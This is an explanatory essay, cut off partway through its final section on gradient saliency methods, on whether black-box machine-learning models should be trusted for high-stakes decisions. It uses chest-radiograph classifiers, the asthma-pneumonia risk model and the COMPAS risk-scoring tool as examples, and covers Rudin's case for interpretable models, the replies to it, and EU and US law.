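# Interpretability as a requirement for trusting algorithmic decisions, with medical imaging and bias detection as examples

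## How a diagnostic image classifier works and why it is called a black box

A machine-learning model is interpretable to the extent that people can follow how it gets from its input to its output. The deep-learning models now used to analyze medical images are mostly not interpretable. People can see the X-ray that goes in and the answer that comes out, but nobody, including the developers, can follow the millions of small calculations in between and explain why they led to that answer. Some researchers conclude that people who make high-stakes decisions, such as doctors and judges, should not rely on models like these. Others think that good enough test results can make up for not understanding the model. The dispute also matters for bias, because a hospital cannot tell from a model's calculations whether it works as well for women as for men, or for Black patients as for white ones.

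Medical imaging is a useful example because AI models are already in use there. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices for sale, keeps a public list of those that use AI. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices on it, 1,230 of them in radiology. The FDA authorized 6 of the listed devices in 2015 and 335 in 2025. The count is approximate. *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, notes that it covers decisions only through 29 June 2026 and misses some devices because the FDA finds entries by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. Some of the listed devices also don't make diagnoses (one recent entry is a planning tool for vascular imaging).

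A device on the list may also go unused. A survey in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) found that about a quarter of US hospitals were using FDA-cleared imaging AI in 2022. Every British radiology department responded to the 2025 workforce census behind the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. The census found that 75% of departments used AI, up from 69% a year earlier, and 58% used it to help radiologists identify features of interest on scans.

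Authorization is weak evidence that a device helps patients. By Mesko's count, 1,553 of the 1,614 devices were authorized through 510(k), a route in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and needs no new clinical trial. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and journals for every AI device cleared by December 2025 and found evaluations on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions for only three.

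### One radiograph, from pixels to a call

A diagnostic image classifier is a program that scores how strongly an image points to each finding on a fixed list. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes one that scores chest radiographs for 14 findings, including pneumonia, effusion (fluid around the lungs), edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart).

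The program first shrinks the radiograph to 320 by 320 pixels, each a whole number from 0 for black to 255 for white. Those 102,400 numbers are the classifier's only input. They go into DenseNet-121, a network of 121 layers. Each layer takes numbers from earlier layers, multiplies them by stored weights, adds up the products and passes on the results. Near the end of the network, the radiograph has become a grid of 10 by 10 positions, each with 1,024 numbers. A position corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, though its numbers also depend on the surrounding pixels.

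Each of the 1,024 numbers is the value of a feature, which measures how strongly a visual pattern is present at that spot. Nobody chose the patterns. A few may match something a radiologist would recognize, like a blurred lung border, but the training doesn't require this.

The program then averages each feature over the 100 positions, which leaves 1,024 numbers, f₁ to f₁₀₂₄, for the radiograph as a whole. For every finding it holds a separate set of weights, w₁ to w₁₀₂₄, and a constant b, and it computes

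z = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄f₁₀₂₄

and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The squeezed number is the score for that finding. (Chapagai and colleagues also run the mirror image of the radiograph through the network and average the two scores.)

The program flags a finding when its score is at or above a decision threshold. For example, if the score for effusion is 0.62 and the threshold is 0.55, the program flags effusion. Each finding has its own threshold, which Chapagai and colleagues set at the value that best balanced missed findings against false flags on radiographs kept out of training.

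Training sets the network's roughly seven million weights. Chapagai and colleagues started with weights that earlier researchers had fitted to ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and then repeatedly ran 76,491 labelled chest radiographs through the network. After each small batch, the training procedure compared the network's scores with the labels and adjusted every weight slightly to bring them closer. Because most findings are rare, the procedure counted a radiograph that shows a finding up to eight times as heavily as one that does not. As a result, a score is not a probability. If radiographs with a finding count eight times as heavily, a perfectly fitted network would give 0.5 to a radiograph with only a one-in-nine chance of showing it.

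DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network. It slides small filters, which are grids of weights often only 3 by 3, across the image and records how well the pixels at each position match each filter. The next layer applies its own filters to those results, so successive layers combine simple patterns such as edges into larger ones.

Chapagai and colleagues also trained a vision transformer, a newer design. It cuts the same radiograph into 400 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of 768 numbers. Each layer then updates every patch's list by mixing in numbers from all the other patches, in proportions it computes from what the patches contain. This mixing is called attention. It lets a patch at the top of one lung affect a patch at the bottom of the other from the first layer on, whereas a convolutional filter covers only its own neighborhood. One extra list, tied to no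 patch, collects information from all of them, and the model computes the 14 scores from that list.

### Where the labels come from

Training needs tens of thousands of labelled images, and radiologists are too few and too expensive to label that many by hand. Dataset builders usually extract the labels from reports that radiologists wrote during ordinary care. The radiographs in the study by Chapagai and colleagues come from ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) labelled in this way. Irvin and colleagues (2019) did the same in *CheXpert* for 224,316 radiographs of 65,240 patients at Stanford. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain and colleagues, 2021) describes how the CheXpert program reads the summary section of a report and marks each finding as positive, negative or uncertain, or leaves it blank if the report does not mention it.

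Text mining can produce wrong labels because the program misreads the report or because the report differs from the image, since a visible finding may go unmentioned. *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (2021) measured the combined effect of these errors by comparing the output of several labelling programs with the labels of CheXpert's test set, which a panel of radiologists had assigned by examining the images themselves. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a program finds most of the true positives and rarely adds false ones. The best program, VisualCheXbert, scored 0.73 on average across findings, and the next best scored 0.55.

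Those scores are low for labels called "ground truth". The alternative is expert consensus, in which several radiologists read each image and agree on a label. This is much more reliable but also much more expensive, so researchers mostly use it for test sets. VinDr-CXR, a collection from two hospitals in Hanoi, has a test set of 3,000 radiographs, each labeled by the consensus of five radiologists.

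### Sensitivity, false positive rate and AUROC

Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 radiographs, of which 100 show an effusion (the counts are invented for illustration).

| | Effusion present | Effusion absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier flags as positive, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of healthy cases that it flags as positive, here 90 out of 900, or 0.10. More than half of the 170 flags are wrong despite this low rate, because healthy patients far outnumber diseased ones. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, between 47% and 66% of the flags from real classifiers were false, depending on the model and the hospital.

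Lowering the threshold raises both sensitivity and the false positive rate, so a developer can improve either number by making the other worse. This makes it hard to compare two classifiers using a single pair of numbers from each. The usual solution is to compare their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores above a randomly chosen healthy one. If three diseased patients score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and two healthy ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the diseased patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

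On radiographs from the hospital that supplied the training data, the convolutional network reached an average AUROC of 0.847 over the 14 findings, and the vision transformer reached 0.837. These figures depend on the labels as well as on the models. Over the ten findings that could be compared, the convolutional network averaged 0.829 at the original hospital and 0.893 in Hanoi, although it had never trained on radiographs from Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues regard this increase as consistent with the cleaner Vietnamese labels.

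A model can have a good AUROC and still make useless calls, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on where the threshold falls among them. When Chapagai and colleagues tested the convolutional network on radiographs from Stanford, it still generally ranked those with edema above those without, with an AUROC of 0.83. But the scores fell differently around the threshold that had suited the NIH data, and sensitivity for edema dropped from 0.424 to 0.008. The network flagged only one of the 121 radiographs that showed edema, and the vision transformer flagged none.

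### Two senses of "black box"

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for a model that is too complicated for any person to comprehend, and also for a proprietary model, whose owner keeps its workings secret. A model can fit one meaning without the other. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is secret, but Rudin cites evidence that it is not complicated. DenseNet-121 is too complicated to comprehend, but its design is public, and anyone who trains a copy can print out every weight.

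Having the weights does not help much in understanding the classifier. Rudin points out that when a complicated model is not secret, people at least know which variables it uses. That helps somewhat when the variables are age and criminal record, but very little when they are 102,400 pixels, none of which means anything alone. The classifier's last step is easy to follow because it is only a weighted sum, but it sums 1,024 unnamed features, each the product of more than a hundred layers of arithmetic. A network like this sold without its weights would be a black box both because it is secret and because it is too complicated to understand, and publishing the weights would remove only the secrecy.

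An interpretable model is constrained so that people can follow its own computation. Rudin thinks no single definition fits every field, and describes a spectrum from models whose variables people can understand together to models with only light restrictions on their form. One model at the transparent end predicts re-arrest from age and the number of past crimes, using three if-then rules that a judge could apply by hand.

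A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run after training, and the model remains a black box. The procedure might, for instance, produce a heat map that colors the parts of a radiograph by how much each contributed to the score. Such an explanation can be wrong about the model, whereas the three rules are an exact description because they are everything the model computes. Rudin's case against explaining black boxes starts from this difference.

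### Trust and warranted trust

People often say they want explanations so that they can trust a model. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) distinguish trust, which is an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the model, and point out that either can exist without the other. They call a model trustworthy with respect to an explicit "contract", such as giving correct diagnoses for a certain kind of patient, if it can fulfil that contract.

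Warranted trust is reliance based on good evidence that the system is reliable for the case at hand. Jacovi and colleagues give a causal test for it, which is whether the user's trust would fall if someone made the model worse. A doctor who trusts a program because its interface looks polished would still trust it after someone damaged the model, so that trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent.

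They see two sources of warranted trust and illustrate both with doctors. A patient may trust a doctor who supports a diagnosis with respectable studies, because the patient can see the reasoning and it is of the right kind. Or the patient may trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses, without following the reasoning. An interpretable model allows the first kind of trust, provided that the user knows enough medicine to judge the reasoning. With a black box, only a post hoc explanation could provide that kind of trust, and only if it accurately reflects how the model works.

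The remaining basis for trust is a track record, which is how people come to trust most software. According to Jacovi and colleagues, a track record justifies trust only if the test cases resemble the cases the user will meet later. The edema threshold does not meet this condition. Its results at the NIH were fair evidence about patients there, but a doctor at Stanford who relied on them would have missed 120 of 121 cases.

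## The argument against relying on black boxes for high-stakes decisions

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants people who make high-stakes decisions to use interpretable models instead of black boxes, and to stop treating post hoc explanations as a remedy. Her argument has four premises:

1. Anyone who decides about another person's health or freedom should rely only on outputs whose grounds people can check.
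2. People cannot check the grounds of a black box's output.
3. A post hoc explanation does not repair this, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model.
4. People can usually build an interpretable model that is just as accurate.

Rudin never quite states the first premise, though the rest of her case depends on it. Together with the second and third, it would rule out black boxes altogether. The fourth implies that giving them up would not usually reduce accuracy, so Rudin can propose something milder than a ban. Her proposed mandate would forbid deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. She also suggests a weaker rule requiring organizations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are.

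The mandate would still let a company sell a black box that was more accurate than every interpretable model. Someone who finds the first premise much too strict can therefore accept the mandate, because when two models are equally accurate, it is better to have the one that can be checked. The serious disagreement is about black boxes that are more accurate. In those cases, the first premise would require patients to accept extra missed diagnoses so that their doctors can follow the reasoning.

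### Explaining a black box or replacing it

Rudin objects to post hoc explanations partly on logical grounds. If an explanation captured everything a model computes, it could replace the model, which would mean the model was interpretable all along. Any explanation of a real black box must therefore differ from it somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a doctor cannot tell whether a particular patient falls in that 10%. Even an explanation that always matched the model's outputs could misrepresent how the model reached them, because two models can give the same answers using different variables.

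Rudin's claim that "explanations must be wrong" is a little too strong, because an explanation can leave things out without being false. In her own example, a bank might turn down loans using hundreds of rules, any one of which is enough for a refusal, and show each rejected applicant only a rule that applied. That explanation omits nearly the whole model but is correct. The bank can give it only because the model is interpretable. Nobody can read the reason for a deep network's decision off its weights, so a separate procedure has to estimate it. Users cannot tell a good estimate from a bad one by looking, and this weaker claim is enough for Rudin's argument. Experiments are needed to determine how often heat maps misrepresent a classifier.

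Some defenders of black boxes agree with her on this point. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, imagine a program that explains why a classifier called a mole a melanoma. The doctor gets an appealing picture but still needs a reason to believe that it represents what the classifier did, because the explaining program is also opaque. Durán and Jongsma take this as an argument against transparency in general. But by "transparency" they mean adding a second program to interpret the first, so their argument does not apply to a model that people could follow from the start.

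Rudin's evidence that interpretable models can match black boxes comes mostly from structured data, meaning tables where each column already stands for something, like age or blood pressure. When her team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms they tried differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. They gained much more by reading the models to find and fix errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, so interpretability can raise accuracy in work like this.

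Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models in many fields. For a finite dataset, there are usually many models that perform almost equally well but work differently. Rudin calls this collection the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model too. This isn't guaranteed, since a million good neural networks could all be incomprehensible, and Rudin presents the idea as a theory that still needs testing. She concedes that deep learning brought major gains for images and that interpretability is harder to define there. As evidence that interpretable models can still work for images, she cites a type of network that compares parts of an image with stored examples. She reports that it is about as accurate as the black boxes it is based on.

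### Asthma and pneumonia

In a famous medical case, a readable model exposed a danger. In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large project studied whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted patient characteristics. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

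One rule alarmed researchers who were building models to predict deaths from pneumonia. It came from a model made up of readable if-then rules, and it assigned a lower risk of death to patients with a history of asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used this prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that had kept asthmatics alive.

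The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have removed it, for example by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they had no way to find out what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend against admitting them too. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight, which the researchers could set to zero or make positive.

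Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They used a more flexible kind of model that people can still read:

g(p) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted chance of death, and g converts it to a scale on which separate contributions can be added. Each fⱼ is a graph showing how one characteristic, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of characteristics, such as age and cancer. With 46 characteristics and the 10 most useful pairs, the model consists of 56 graphs. The age graph contributes −0.25 for patients under 50 and about 0.35 for those over 85. The asthma graph lowers the predicted risk, as in the 1990s, but a doctor can repair the model by deleting or redrawing that graph.

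The readable model was also the most accurate of those they compared. Its AUROC was 0.858, against 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for random forests (both black boxes made of many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. On a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it tied with boosted trees at 0.783. This is good evidence for Rudin's fourth premise when the data are tables, but weak evidence when they are images. The pneumonia data included chest X-ray findings, such as effusion and lung collapse, but only as yes-or-no entries recorded after someone had read the X-rays. A classifier that starts from pixels has no equivalent of the asthma graph, which a doctor could delete from the readable model.

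One could argue that the model was fine and the planned use was the mistake. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, agrees that the unedited model is correct for actuarial purposes. A health insurer wants to know who will die under the usual care, and asthmatics who get that care are at lower risk. The same model needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. On this view, the researchers needed to think harder about which questions their data could answer, and they could have done that without interpreting any model.

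An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught the model's mistake of rating asthmatics as low risk. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, and the asthmatics among them had also received intensive care, which lowered their risk. Predicting low risk for asthmatics would therefore have improved the model's score. A clinical trial might have revealed the mistake, but it would have harmed the asthmatic patients in it. Reading the model revealed the mistake with little effort and without harming anyone.

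Reading a model has limits too, since it works only when the reader knows enough medicine to be surprised. Any doctor will object to asthma as a protective factor. But the new model also lowered the risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues could only say that they suspected the same cause. A doctor who redraws the asthma graph also can't determine from the data how high to draw it. The alarm in the 1990s came from a rule-based model trained alongside the networks, so one lesson could be to train a readable model on the same data as a check, even if a hospital ends up using a black box. That would expose faults in the data, but not all of their effects on the black box.

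### A wrong answer to question 19

Criminal justice is the other standard example. COMPAS, the secret risk-scoring tool that US courts use, also has a version for parole boards. In *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society in New York, described the case of Glenn Rodríguez. He had spent 26 years in prison for taking part, at sixteen, in an armed robbery in which an employee died. He had trained service dogs, taken college classes and gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction. In July 2016 the board denied him parole, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

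In Wexler's account, the prison's evaluator ticked yes to question 19 on the form, which asked whether Rodríguez appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues". People often describe this as a typing error, but the question asks for an opinion. The answer conflicted with his record. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, treated the weight of each answer as a trade secret, so nobody outside the company could tell whether this one had mattered.

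Rodríguez found out by comparing his assessment with those of other prisoners. One prisoner with a different score had the same answers except on question 19. When the prison reassessed a third man and changed only that answer, from yes to no, his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. Rodríguez complained, and a prison official agreed in writing that his answer should change, but nobody changed it. He went before the board again in January 2017 with the same score, and this time it released him.

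Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, say that the prisoner could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the error had affected his score. That fits Wexler's account only loosely, since the other prisoners' forms were rather good evidence. But he needed luck and friends to obtain that evidence, and his form was still not corrected. Rudin, Wang and Coker conclude that letting people see their own answers is not enough and that the scoring formula must also be public.

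Mistakes like this are probably common. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Rudin's alternative is the three-rule model, which predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, and for anyone with more than three earlier offenses.

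Rodríguez's case is stronger evidence against secret models than against complicated ones, since COMPAS is secret but probably not complicated. He needed someone to change one answer and run the program again. The same test would work just as well on a neural network with seven million weights, if people had access to it. A published formula would also have let anyone notice the enormous weight of question 19 before a prisoner lost his parole hearing because of it.

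COMPAS also shows how a post hoc explanation can go wrong. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica fitted a simple linear formula to COMPAS scores, found that race had a large weight and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Rudin, Wang and Coker reproduced the formula but rejected the conclusion. COMPAS scores fall steeply with age among young adults and more slowly later on, so a formula that is linear in age fits badly. Black defendants in the data were younger, with a median age of 27 against 33 for white defendants, so race could make up for the poor fit on age. When the researchers used more flexible models, adding race hardly improved the predictions. They suspect that COMPAS depends on race only weakly once age and criminal history are accounted for. But they could not reconstruct most of the rest of the score from their data, so this is also a hypothesis about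 a secret formula, which may be biased or may only look biased.

Secret tools remain in use despite these criticisms. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years after COMPAS rated him high risk. Loomis argued that the tool had unconstitutionally counted his being male against him, but he could not show how much weight it gave to sex. (The three-rule model also uses sex, but everyone can see that it does.) The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as the law blog Written Description (2017) noted. New York's parole board was still using COMPAS in 2023, when a law professor criticized its lack of transparency in an op-ed described in Fordham Law's *Times Union* (2023). *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* reports that hundreds of US jurisdictions use the tool.

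### Doctors and judges are opaque too

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. The philosopher Alex John London uses such cases to argue against Rudin's first premise. In a passage quoted in *Putting explainable AI in context*, he argues that the opacity of machine learning is "not radically different from routine aspects of medical decision-making". Doctors are justified in prescribing lithium because trials have shown that it works. London wants AI to be tested just as carefully for whether it helps, and he warns that patients suffer when people put explanations ahead of tests.

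Medical history gives him some support. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, because they had a plausible theory that this would prevent recurrence. They could explain their reasoning clearly, but trials eventually showed that it was wrong and that less drastic operations worked as well.

Lunde found that hardly any AI devices have the kind of evidence on patient outcomes that drug trials provide, which weakens the comparison. London could fairly reply that this is a reason to run the trials. Until someone does, though, a hospital that buys a typical imaging device has neither an explanation nor the kind of evidence that justifies using lithium without one. Test results for a classifier also carry over to new hospitals less reliably than those for a pill, because the chemical is the same everywhere but images can differ enough to make a decision threshold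 useless, as happened with edema at Stanford.

London's side of the debate has called the preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice". In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard respond that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build the interpretable one. They also argue that a system's accuracy on its own matters less than what happens when people use it.

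In Copenhagen, a black box performed well but made little difference. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) examines a program the city's emergency service introduced to listen to calls and alert the dispatcher when it detects a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognize about 75% of cardiac arrests unaided. On recorded calls, the program caught more and caught them sooner, in some cases by minutes. A randomized trial then confirmed its performance, but dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognize a significantly larger share of cardiac arrests than those who did not. They rarely acted on the alerts as they should have. The program gave no reasons, so a dispatcher could not easily tell a good alert from a bad one. It also raised many false alarms, and because the trial did not separate the two causes, it would be premature to blame the lack of explanations.

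Increasing dispatchers' trust in such a program by any means available would not help either. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* reports that specialists agreed that only warranted trust in medical AI should be promoted. An explanation that made dispatchers more likely to follow good and bad alerts alike would not meet that standard.

Zerilli and colleagues (2019) make a related objection in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. Nobody can inspect a judge's brain, and the reasons people give for their decisions are often a poor guide to what caused them. They argue that if society accepts judges' decisions on the strength of stated reasons, it applies a double standard when it demands to see a machine's inner workings.

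Rudin, Wang and Coker concede that a judge's thinking is also a black box, one that produces inconsistent and error-prone decisions. They warn that abolishing COMPAS without a transparent replacement would leave courts relying on it, which they see as another argument for the three rules. The double standard is a problem only for someone who wants to replace a black-box model with an unaided human. An interpretable model that performs equally well would be better than either.

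The objection has more force for images, where such a model may not be available, and it exposes an ambiguity in the first premise. "Grounds" can mean what caused a decision or what justifies it. An appeal court can check whether the facts and the law support a judgment without knowing whether the written reasons were what moved the judge. A radiologist can sometimes treat a classifier in the same way. If the classifier flags an effusion, the radiologist can check the diagnosis by looking for fluid at the bottom of the lung, without understanding how the classifier works.

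Having a radiologist check the classifier's output works well for findings that a person can confirm by eye. It fails when the classifier detects something the radiologist can't see, which is when a classifier would be most valuable. It also works badly for negatives, because a radiologist who has to search every unflagged image for missed disease is doing the whole job again. In those cases the doctor has to rely on the classifier itself, and needs a reason to trust it.

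### Is proven reliability enough?

Durán and Jongsma think people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the process that produced it is reliable, even if nobody can follow the process. They call this view computational reliabilism. The evidence for reliability comes from outside the model. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies the view to forensic science, lists methods, standards and metrics, along with good practice in developing and maintaining the algorithm and its data. Under this view, occasional errors are acceptable as long as the algorithm is reliable overall.

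Durán and Jongsma argue that a black box's reliability justifies believing its diagnosis but does not by itself justify acting on it, because treatment also depends on professional judgment and on what the patient wants. They are sometimes cited as if they had shown that a reliable black box is all a doctor needs. In their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, and they focus on the gap between justified belief and justified action. Durán and Jongsma's *Response to our reviewers* lists two widespread worries about their view: whether it is a real alternative to transparency, and whether it can deliver trust when reliability is necessary but not sufficient for trust.

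Rudin argues that even a very reliable black box is hard to combine with information the model lacks, which decision-makers often have. COMPAS omits the seriousness of the current charge, so judges are supposed to account for it themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this. Adding a fact that the score already includes counts it twice, while failing to add one that it omits loses information. A radiologist who sees an old scar on a lung faces the same problem, because the classifier may have recognized the scar and discounted it, or mistaken it for disease. An interpretable model would let the radiologist check which happened, but even precise knowledge of a black box's average error rate would not show which way to adjust its result.

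How much this matters depends on whether doctors adjust scores well, which is an empirical question. If their adjustments mostly make the scores worse, a hospital might do better to use the scores unadjusted.

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions whether interpretability should be the goal. People ask for it because they want other things, such as justified diagnoses, freedom from discrimination or a way to contest a decision. It makes sense to ask what would achieve each of these aims, and often it is something other than interpretability. Rodríguez wanted to contest a decision, and access to the program would have met that need. A hospital that wants to know whether a classifier misses more disease in women can compare its sensitivity in women and men without knowing how it works internally.

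This seems right about any aim that people can name in advance, but the asthma case is harder to handle this way. Nobody had set out to test how the models treated asthmatics, and the project's researchers worried most about patterns that had not occurred to anyone. Someone who reads a model can find a problem that nobody thought to test for, and it is hard to find a substitute for that. Even Rudin gives post hoc explanations some credit here. She thinks one would have been enough to reveal that a neural network had picked up on the word "portable" printed on X-rays.

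Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, accept Rudin's criticism of post hoc explanations but draw a different conclusion. They do not think a doctor can use current methods to decide whether to believe the output for a particular patient. A heat map may show which part of an image influenced a classifier, but the doctor still has to guess what mattered there, and people tend to assume it was something sensible. They want developers to validate black boxes thoroughly rather than switch to interpretable models. This would include testing them at hospitals that did not supply the training data and in different groups of patients. They would keep explanation methods for developers who are looking for faults in a model as a whole.

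Rudin and Ghassemi's group both oppose giving doctors heat maps, but they disagree about what doctors should have instead. Much of that disagreement depends on accuracy. If interpretable image classifiers perform as well as black boxes, a hospital can use a model that is both validated and interpretable, and the dispute mostly disappears. If they don't, someone has to decide how many missed diagnoses to accept in exchange for interpretability, and Rudin's argument provides no way to set that number.

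Marzyeh Ghassemi is also one of the nearly fifty researchers who called for an end to explainable AI in its present form in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). They repeat almost exactly Rudin's logical point that a second model completely faithful to the first would show that the first had never been a black box. They think the field rests on confusions too deep for better methods to fix. One study they cite looked at 34 systems that generate explanations and found that most gave users little help in making sense of the AI. Letting users interact with a system and see how it adapts helped most, but few systems allowed this.

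They would put most of the effort into verification, in which qualified experts test an AI system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify the system without making any claim about how it works inside. They also want research on the internal workings of models to continue as a separate technical field. The second premise therefore remains open to revision. Under their definition, a black box may be opaque only temporarily, and to some people but not others, so a network that nobody can follow today might later become readable to specialists, though perhaps not to doctors.

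The call is narrower than its title suggests. It concerns post hoc explanations meant to build users' trust, and explicitly excludes models that are interpretable from the start. It therefore supports Rudin's third premise and is neutral on her fourth. The verification it recommends would also have missed the asthma problem, because checking predictions against real outcomes would have confirmed that asthmatics with pneumonia rarely died. Finding the problem required an expert to ask *why* they rarely died, and that question came up because someone could read a rule.

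### What the law requires

Neither European nor American law requires diagnostic models to be interpretable. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a phone company had refused someone a contract because of an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that the person was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used the data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be, and such an explanation can be given for a black box. The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it generally excludes diagnoses that radiologists make with a program's help.

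Article 86 of the EU's AI Act grants a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision, but only for uses listed in Annex III. These include sorting emergency calls, so the article probably covers programs like Copenhagen's. Diagnostic devices count as high-risk under a different part of the Act, so Article 86 does not cover them. Under the Act's original timetable, the article was to apply from August 2026 and the requirements for AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the device requirements by up to a year. Those requirements oblige makers to give users enough information to interpret a system's output, which is much less demanding than requiring the model itself to be interpretable.

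In the United States, some software that advises doctors is not regulated as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Congress did not extend this exemption to software that analyzes medical images, so imaging classifiers have to go through the FDA, which asks for evidence of safety and performance. In guiding principles published in 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators encourage companies to explain a model's logic where they can, but do not require it.

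## How saliency and attribution methods compute a heat map

The usual way to explain an image classifier's output is to show a heat map beside it. If the classifier flags an effusion, the map might color the base of one lung red and leave the rest of the radiograph clear. An attribution method determines the colors by giving each pixel or region a number for its share in the classifier's score. These methods differ in what they measure, so one classifier and one radiograph can produce several different maps, each correct about what its method measures. People nonetheless tend to read the red area as the part of the image the model used.

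### Gradients

The simplest method measures how much the classifier's score changes when a pixel is made slightly brighter. Testing every pixel of a 320 by 320 radiograph this way would take 102,400 runs of the classifier. Backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to work out how to adjust the weights, can instead compute the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the score changes with each pixel, in a single pass backward through the network.

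Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned the gradient into a heat map with the formula

Mᵢ = |∂z/∂xᵢ|

xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, z is the raw score before the network converts it to a value between 0 and 1, and the bars denote absolute value. They used the raw score because, when class probabilities must sum to 100%, the probability of one class can rise just because the scores of the others fall. They reasoned that if a score is a weighted sum of pixels, the pixels with the largest weights matter most. A deep network's score is far from a weighted sum, but a weighted sum approximates it for images very close to the one being examined, and the gradient gives the weights.

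A bright spot on a gradient map therefore marks a pixel where a tiny change would alter the score a lot, whereas a doctor usually wants to know what made the score as high as it is.

Gradient maps also look like static, with bright specks scattered over the whole image. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the gradient fluctuates over distances too small to mean anything. They changed a photograph so slightly that nobody could see the difference. The network still classified it correctly, but the gradient at a single pixel swung widely. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image n times, compute a gradient map for each noisy copy and average the maps:

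M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

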